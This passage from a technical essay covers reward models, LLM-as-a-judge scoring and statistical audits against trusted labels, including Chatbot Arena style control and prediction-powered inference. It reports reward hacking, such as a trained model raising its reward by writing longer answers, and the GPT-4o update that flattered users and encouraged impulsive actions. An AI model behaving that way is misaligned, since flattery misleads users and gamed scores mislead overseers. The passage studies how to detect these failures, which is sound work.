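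Accuracy is a much weaker guide for reinforcement learning. The same team trained the language model Tulu 3 8B, which had averaged 54.1 on nine tests, against 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to an average close to 60. The exceptions were reward models built from a different starting model or trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of these had top benchmark scores but often did not improve the language model at all.

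The team reported the best saved version from each training run, which hides any decline that came later. A developer without a trusted test wouldn't know when to stop training.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain part of the difference between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the language model is likely to write, the gradient is close to zero. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the scores for answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A reward model can therefore order every pair correctly and still make training very slow.

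The test used a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, and six reward models adjusted to a common scale. Five were trained on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and other models' answers. The sixth was the gold model with its scores compressed, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. The table shows how each property correlated with the gain in gold score after one pass through the training prompts.

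| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Variance of its scores | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on Pythia's answers | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.507 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.940 |

Six models are too few to treat these numbers as precise. Among the five ordinary models, those with higher variance were always more accurate on Pythia's own answers, so only the squeezed model can separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy. Training against it was much slower than training against less accurate models, which shows that variance does affect training speed.

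High variance does not guarantee a good result either. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models, and the least accurate one had the highest variance. It produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the gold score. Which reward model worked best depended on the language model being trained. They also found that reward models did badly if they were accurate on other models' answers but not on those of the model being trained. A developer should therefore measure accuracy on that model's own answers.

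Training with a Bradley-Terry loss tends to spread scores out, while squared error pulls them towards the mean. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can undo uniform shrinkage, but it can't help if an aggregator gives all the typical answers almost the same score.

Some errors in a score can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified form of reinforcement learning. If the answers have nothing in common, training pushes each one up or down in proportion to its probability times the gap between its score and the average.

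Suppose a model writes a bad answer worth 4 with probability 0.70, a mediocre one worth 6 with probability 0.29, and an excellent one worth 9 with probability 0.01. The average score is 4.63. The push towards each answer is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. This is 0.29 × 1.37 = 0.40 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 4.37 = 0.04 for the excellent one, so training at first mostly makes the mediocre answer more likely. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 4, the average falls to 4.05 and only the excellent answer gets a positive push. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can stall training for an arbitrarily long time.

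They also prove that, for a fixed amount of training, wrong scores for sufficiently improbable answers hardly matter. The probability below which this holds falls exponentially as training gets longer, so the result is compatible with the example of the exploit that made up one answer in 1,000. When they used these ideas to weight ranking errors by expected harm, the weighted accuracy usually predicted the trained model's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

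With larger language models, a judge's accuracy can also fail to predict the results of training with it. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which performed about equally well on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

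*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar problem with reward models of different sizes. A model trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics contest was about 3% higher. Results on coding tests differed by less than 1%, so the harm from using the smaller reward model also depends on the task.

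### Experiments that change only the loss

Few studies change only the loss and then optimise the fitted score. Chowdhury and colleagues did this with film reviews, and the corrected loss clearly performed better. Sun and colleagues came close to doing so when they compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers. Both studies used existing models to supply the labels and the true scores.

Nishimori and colleagues also kept the data fixed, but trained the language model directly on comparisons, so there was no separate score to optimise. Besides the UltraFeedback results, they report win rates for a dataset of conversations that Anthropic collected.

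| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 85.1% | 79.7% |

The sigmoid loss beat the logistic loss at every noise level. The ramp loss, which is also symmetric, did best of the three at 20% noise but lost nearly all of its advantage over the logistic loss at 40%. Each figure averages ten rounds of sampling answers, which doesn't capture variation between training runs. All the methods used the same penalty setting, but they may still have moved the model different distances from where it started. Plotting true quality against distance for each loss would show whether one loss delays the peak in true quality or just moves the model less.

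Zhang and colleagues tracked a gold score while optimising, using prompts unlike the training data. Their joint model of comparisons and ratings gave the best gold scores under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. An alternative that modelled length separately improved the gold score slightly under best-of-n but lowered it under reinforcement learning.

Averaging the scores of two separately trained models, one for comparisons and one for ratings, had the opposite problem. The gold score rose steadily under reinforcement learning, but under best-of-n sampling the average did worse than the comparison model alone. The researchers attribute this to the weak rating model. They limited the ratings to answers that also appeared in the comparisons, which makes the test fairer. But the ratings still carried extra information, so the joint model's success may not be due to the squared-error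 loss.

Benchmark tests can't fill this gap, because a model that does better on a benchmark may not do better when the preference score it predicts is optimised. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained many models on the HelpSteer2 ratings and comparisons and found that regression beat Bradley-Terry by a large margin on benchmarks, whereas the two nearly tied in Wang and colleagues' experiment with a larger model.

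The missing experiment for an aggregator of judge scores would be fairly cheap, because the judges would need to score a large pool of answers only once. A developer could then fit the aggregator with squared error, absolute error, an ordinal loss and a pairwise loss, use each version to pick the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 answers, and ask people to rate the picks, which would be most of the cost.

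### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. This resembles an aggregator whose weights the developer chooses. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of users' saved information and more recent data.

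OpenAI's updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the launch, offline tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

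OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of label as the training. Its measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Suppose an update lowers the true value of answers by 0.3 points but also makes them more flattering, which adds 0.5 points to their ratings. Average ratings then rise by a net 0.2 points, both in the training data and in the trial. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model's behaviour against a written description of how it should behave, not by whether users had enjoyed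 the conversation.

The timing of the feedback may also have mattered. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Someone who gives a thumbs-up when a chatbot supports a rash decision may regret the decision a month later, but the rating won't reflect that.

OpenAI's accounts don't establish that optimising thumbs ratings makes a model sycophantic. The company changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. It believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and gives no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal.

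The accounts also don't say which loss OpenAI used to turn thumbs into a score, or how sycophancy changed during training. The thumbs signal might have been so biased that any weight on it did harm, or it might have been useful at a low weight and harmful only when optimised too far, as in the 2022 curves. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train versions with different weights on the signal and measure sycophancy at several points in each run. Since the update, OpenAI has said it will include sycophancy tests in its launch process and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release.

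### Style in public votes

Sites such as Chatbot Arena use the Bradley-Terry model to turn visitors' votes into one score per chatbot. If visitors favour long answers with headings and bullet points, a chatbot can climb the ranking by writing that way. A developer who uses these votes to choose between versions of a model is optimising the score, even without training on it.

The usual adjustment, called style control, adds style as an extra predictor, or covariate:

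P(a beats b) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ × style difference),

where s_A and s_B are the two chatbots' scores, and γ measures how strongly voters respond to a difference in style, such as length. The model estimates γ from how the votes between the same two chatbots change when one answer happens to be longer than usual.

Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 55% of votes, so its score is 0.20 higher in the ordinary model. Suppose also that A's answers are one unit longer on average and γ is 0.3. If the length difference is about the same in every vote, A's adjusted score relative to B's is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, and A would win only about 47.5% of votes between answers of equal length. The same votes now rank B above A.

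*Nemotron-Cascade* therefore reports scores with style control on ArenaHard, an automatic benchmark for chatbots. Its largest reward model gave the best results with style control, so the controlled style features don't explain that model's advantage.

A positive γ doesn't prove that voters are biased. Longer answers may win because they contain more useful detail, in which case the adjustment removes part of what people value. Headings may help readers find the relevant paragraph, or they may just look professional. As with ratings, the votes alone can't show which explanation is right. Voters also choose which site to visit and what to ask, so their tastes may differ from those of other users. Prolific's paid raters, for example, did not prefer longer answers.

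A randomised experiment could show more about how style affects votes than any covariate could. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the same answer with or without formatting, or with or without padding that adds no information. Any difference in votes would then be an effect of the style. They could also test which version helped people solve their problem, to learn whether readers should want that style.

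## Audits of a fitted score against a small set of trusted labels

A developer can't run a randomised experiment for every feature that might distort a score, but an audit is a cheaper and more general check. The developer takes a random sample of answers, asks people with more time or expertise than the original raters to judge them, and compares the new ratings with the aggregator's scores.

### Correcting an average

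Suppose the aggregator gives 10,000 answers an average score of 7.2. Careful raters then judge another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source. On these 200, the aggregator averages 7.1 and the raters average 6.5, so the aggregator scores 0.6 too high. Subtracting this error from the full average gives

7.2 − (7.1 − 6.5) = 6.6.

The estimate is slightly above the raters' own 6.5 because the aggregator's scores suggest that the audited answers were 0.1 worse than usual.

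Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for scientists who have many machine predictions and few trusted measurements. With n audited and N unaudited answers, the standard error is

√[Var(score − rating)/n + Var(score)/N].

If the standard deviation is 1.7 for the differences between scores and ratings and 1.4 for the scores, the standard error of the corrected mean is √(2.89/200 + 1.96/10,000) = 0.12. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.4 to 6.8, which excludes the uncorrected mean of 7.2.

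If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2.2, the average of 200 ratings alone would have a standard error of 0.16. Matching the corrected estimate's precision would take about 330 ratings, so using the aggregator saves about 130.

A weak aggregator can make the estimate worse than the human average alone. A tuned version, PPI++, avoids this by adding only a fraction λ of the adjustment, giving 6.5 + λ(7.2 − 7.1). As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ even if the scores are biased, and a suitable λ guarantees a variance no higher than that of the human labels alone. The gain can be tiny, though. With an R² of 0.08, the highest the fitted judge of summaries could have reached, 200 labels combined with the scores would give an estimate about as precise as 217 labels alone.

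The method assumes that the audited answers come from the same distribution as the rest, and that nobody used the audit labels to fit the aggregator. If the second assumption is false, the audit can miss the error completely. For example, the errors of a least-squares fit with a constant term average zero on its own training labels, so an audit that reuses those labels will always show no bias.

A gap of 0.6 could also arise without any drift in the score, if the careful raters are stricter than the original ones. To check, the developer can have the careful raters rate some of the original training answers too. If the gap is also 0.6 on those answers, it was present from the start.

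### What a corrected average leaves wrong

Subtracting the average error from every score doesn't change the order of any two answers, and it can make some scores less accurate. Suppose the aggregator scores long answers 1.5 points too high and short ones correctly, and 40% of answers are long. The average error is 0.6 points. Subtracting 0.6 from every score leaves long answers 0.9 points too high and makes short ones 0.6 points too low.

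The confidence interval also gives little protection against rare failures. If exploits make up one answer in 1,000, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none.

### Correcting with known error rates

For yes-or-no judgments there is an older correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge approves a good answer with probability q₁ and rejects a bad one with probability q₀. If a share θ of answers are good, the judge approves a share

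p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

This is the formula for flipped labels again. Solving it for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, if a judge approves 60% of answers, the implied share of good answers is 0.3/0.6 = 50%. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random, so errors in the estimated rates affect the result much more when the judge is poor.

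*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction. In its example of a judge with these error rates, about 200 human labels produce a 95% interval narrower than 0.1. That example is unusually favourable because the judge approves only 30% of answers, which makes the corrected share zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. If half the answers are good, about 640 labels are needed according to the paper's variance formula, split equally between good and bad answers. Human raters could reach the same precision without the judge by rating about 380 random answers.

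They also calculate that if q₀ and q₁ are equal, both must be above about 85% for this correction to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. Better judges may not solve this, because if two visitors to Chatbot Arena agree 66% of the time, the reliability ceiling limits any judge to matching about 78% of votes.

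*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with many labels, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. In simulations with 2,000 answers, of which 20 to 200 had human labels, and a judge that was right 60% of the time, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

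They then estimated how often Claude Opus 4 beat each of three other models on Chatbot Arena. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, and the methods could use a random 10% of them. The table shows the average width of the 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |

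Without any correction, the interval never contained the true win rate for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. PPI++ clearly did best of the three methods, but the test omits an important baseline, which is to use the human votes alone. By the standard formula, 41 to 49 human votes give an interval 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges apparently saved no human labels. The judges' estimated error rates were so high that even the best possible use of the judges would have narrowed the interval by only about 10%.

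### When the answers change

One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction, as Lee and colleagues show, is that it stays accurate when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's two error rates do not. Suppose the judge from the example approves 78% of answers in an audited set where 80% are good, an error of −2 points. In a new set, only 50% are good and the judge approves 60%. Prediction-powered inference with the old audit adds 2 points and estimates 62%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 50%.

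Those rates can change a lot from one model's answers to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates with two judges.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
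| No correction | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +0.149 | +0.137 |

Using the same error rates for both models' answers made the wrong estimate worse, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. The judges were much less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. For Mistral Large as judge, q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confidently wrong estimate, but the intervals were more than 0.9 wide.

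PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but estimated it at about three times its actual size. Fiedler attributes this to poor judges. An unlucky draw of labelled questions could also explain it, because PPI++ is unbiased when the labels are a random sample, and it overshot by nearly the same amount with both judges. Either way, a developer who changes the model should collect new labels for the new model's answers instead of reusing an old correction.

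### Correcting individual scores

An audit can also be used to adjust each answer's score. In Bridge, the latent-score model by Maia Polo and colleagues, a judge's underlying score s depends on u and on features X of the answer, such as its length:

s = βu + γX.

The method first converts the judge's probabilities for each rating into a single score s. It then fits an ordinal model to the human ratings, with (s − γX)/β in place of the unobserved u. This estimates β, γ and the human cut-offs together.

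They tested it with six judges on 2,780 rated answers from BigGen Bench and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. With 20 to 320 human labels, and averaged over ten random splits, the corrected judges predicted human judgments more accurately than the raw ones and gave better calibrated probabilities. This test left out the features, so s was the only input. If β is positive, the corrected scores rank the answers exactly as s does, so all of the improvement comes from a better scale.

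Adding the features can change the order, and it shows where judges and people differ. All six judges gave longer answers lower scores than people did, on both datasets. On Chatbot Arena, they also gave less credit for creativity and more for bold text. These are associations, so they don't show what caused the differences or whose scores are right. If people overrate long answers and the judge doesn't, the method will add the human bias to the judge's scores.

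Individual coefficients can be misleading, as a test with deliberately biased judges showed. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to penalise headers, the coefficient for headers fell from −0.36 to −1.01, but the one for lists fell further, from −0.17 to −3.06. A developer could therefore learn that a judge dislikes formatting but wrongly conclude that it mainly dislikes lists.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares two methods of correcting a judge's scores to examine how flexible the correction should be. One is a Bayesian linear regression, which multiplies the judge's score by a slope and adds a constant. The other is a neural ordinary differential equation, a small network that moves each score along a learned path and can fit a curve. The paper tests both on the same 200 held-out answers from UltraFeedback.

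| Method | Labels | Mean absolute error | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.738 | 0.896 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 |
| Neural | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 |
| Neural | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 |

Increasing the number of labels beyond 100 helped only the neural method. The linear method just shifts and stretches the scores, which never changes a correlation, so its correlation can't improve.

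This experiment used GPT-4's ratings as the reference and involved no people. Morandi generated the judge's scores from those ratings with a formula that included a curve no straight line can fit, which partly built in the neural method's advantage. Morandi also concludes that with 100 labels the linear method matches the overall distribution of ratings about twice as well as the neural method, with a divergence of 0.031 against 0.058. But the linear method's divergence averaged 0.060 over 50 repetitions, so the 0.031 was probably luck. Morandi ran the neural method only once.

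Neither method can change which answer scores highest. The neural method preserves the order of scores, as an increasing linear function does, because the paths of two different starting scores can't cross.

### Ranking with a score that correlates at only 0.39

In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) argues that judges are poor at measuring quality but good at comparing answers. Sood reanalysed 480 answers that had been scored by GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the trusted reference. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.390, but when Sood paired the answers, the judge agreed with the reference on which one was better 73.6% of the time.

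The second number looks better mainly because it leaves out the pairs on which the judge gave a tie. Those were about 40% of the total, since 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85. Counting each tie as half right lowers the agreement to 64.1%. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution with correlation r, their signs would agree with probability

½ + arcsin(r)/π,

which is 63% for r = 0.39. The comparisons therefore contain about as much information as the correlation suggests.

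Such a judge is still useful for separating good answers from bad ones. When the reference scores of two answers differed by more than 0.3 and the judge didn't tie them, it ranked them correctly 82.0% of the time. It is much less useful for choosing among good answers, because it gives most of them the same score.

Sood also compared answers to the same prompt, which is closer to how developers use a ranking. The judge was right in 22 of the 26 cases without a tie, or 84.6%. But 18 of the 26 involved a deliberately unhelpful model, and the judge got all of those right. It was right in four of the other eight. Eight cases are far too few to show that the judge was guessing, but the 84.6% doesn't measure how well it compares two reasonable answers.

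### Checks that expose a poor proxy

Because an overall average can hide so much, a useful audit compares scores with trusted labels in several places.

| What to check | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Average error by subgroup, such as long and short answers, or each topic | Biases that cancel in the overall average |
| Average error among the top-scored answers | Exploits and other overrated answers that selection will favour |
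| Order of two answers to the same prompt | Scores with the right average that rank answers badly |
| Average error on fresh labels after optimisation | Overrated kinds of answer that were rare before training |

An audit with enough labels overall may have too few to detect bias in a subgroup. If an audit of 200 includes 40 legal questions, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 1.7, their average has a standard error of 1.7/√40 = 0.27, so a measured bias much smaller than half a point could be due to chance. Checking 20 unbiased subgroups at the 5% level also produces one false alarm on average. Maia Polo and colleagues adjust their tests for this when they look for differences across dozens of features.

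The top-scored answers need their own sample. In the example with one exploit per 1,000 answers, a set of 10,000 contains about ten exploits, and these score highest, so labelling the top 20 answers would probably find them all. Choosing the sample by score rather than by human rating is important because an accurate predictor has an average error of zero at every score, but answers that people rated unusually low will look overrated even if the predictor is perfect.

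Fresh labels after optimisation matter most when the score is used as a training reward. Suppose training raises the aggregator's average score from 7.2 to 8.4. If the aggregator still overestimated by 0.6, as it did before training, the true average would have risen from 6.6 to 7.8. But in a new audit of 200 answers, careful raters give the trained model's answers an average of 6.4. The standard error of the difference is about 0.17, so the fall from 6.6 to 6.4 could be chance, but the audit rules out a rise of 1.2. The old correction failed because it was measured on answers from before training, and training changed the answers.

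### When the trusted labels share the bias

An audit can't detect a bias that the careful raters share with the original raters. If both overrate long answers by the same amount, the aggregator's scores will match the careful raters' ratings and the audit will find nothing. Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this, because it estimates the average trusted label, u + b, and can't remove a bias b that those labels contain. Lee and colleagues treat human judgments as the truth. Maia Polo and colleagues let the developer choose the reference, and acknowledge that a reliable one is getting harder to obtain as tasks become more sophisticated.

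An audit can still help if the careful raters are less biased. Suppose the original raters overrate an average answer by 1.0 because of its style, and the careful ones by 0.4. The audit measures only the 0.6 difference, so it corrects the average from 7.2 to 6.6 when the true average is 6.2. This correction is too small but in the right direction. If the careful raters have a different bias, the correction may go in the wrong direction. For example, experts who value technical detail more than users do could make an accurate score look wrong.

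Trusted raters can agree and still share the same errors. It is more useful to collect labels whose errors have a different source, like the expert testers' judgments in the GPT-4o case.

Developers can also test the trusted raters by running the padding experiment on them. With 200 answers per group and ratings with a standard deviation of 2.2, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.22, so developers would probably detect a bias of half a point and could then subtract it.

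Some requests have an outcome that an auditor can measure. If someone asked how to get a stain out of a wool rug, the auditor can ask them whether it came out. For a letter of condolence, there may be nothing to check except a thoughtful reader's judgment, and an audit can then show only how far the score is from that judgment.
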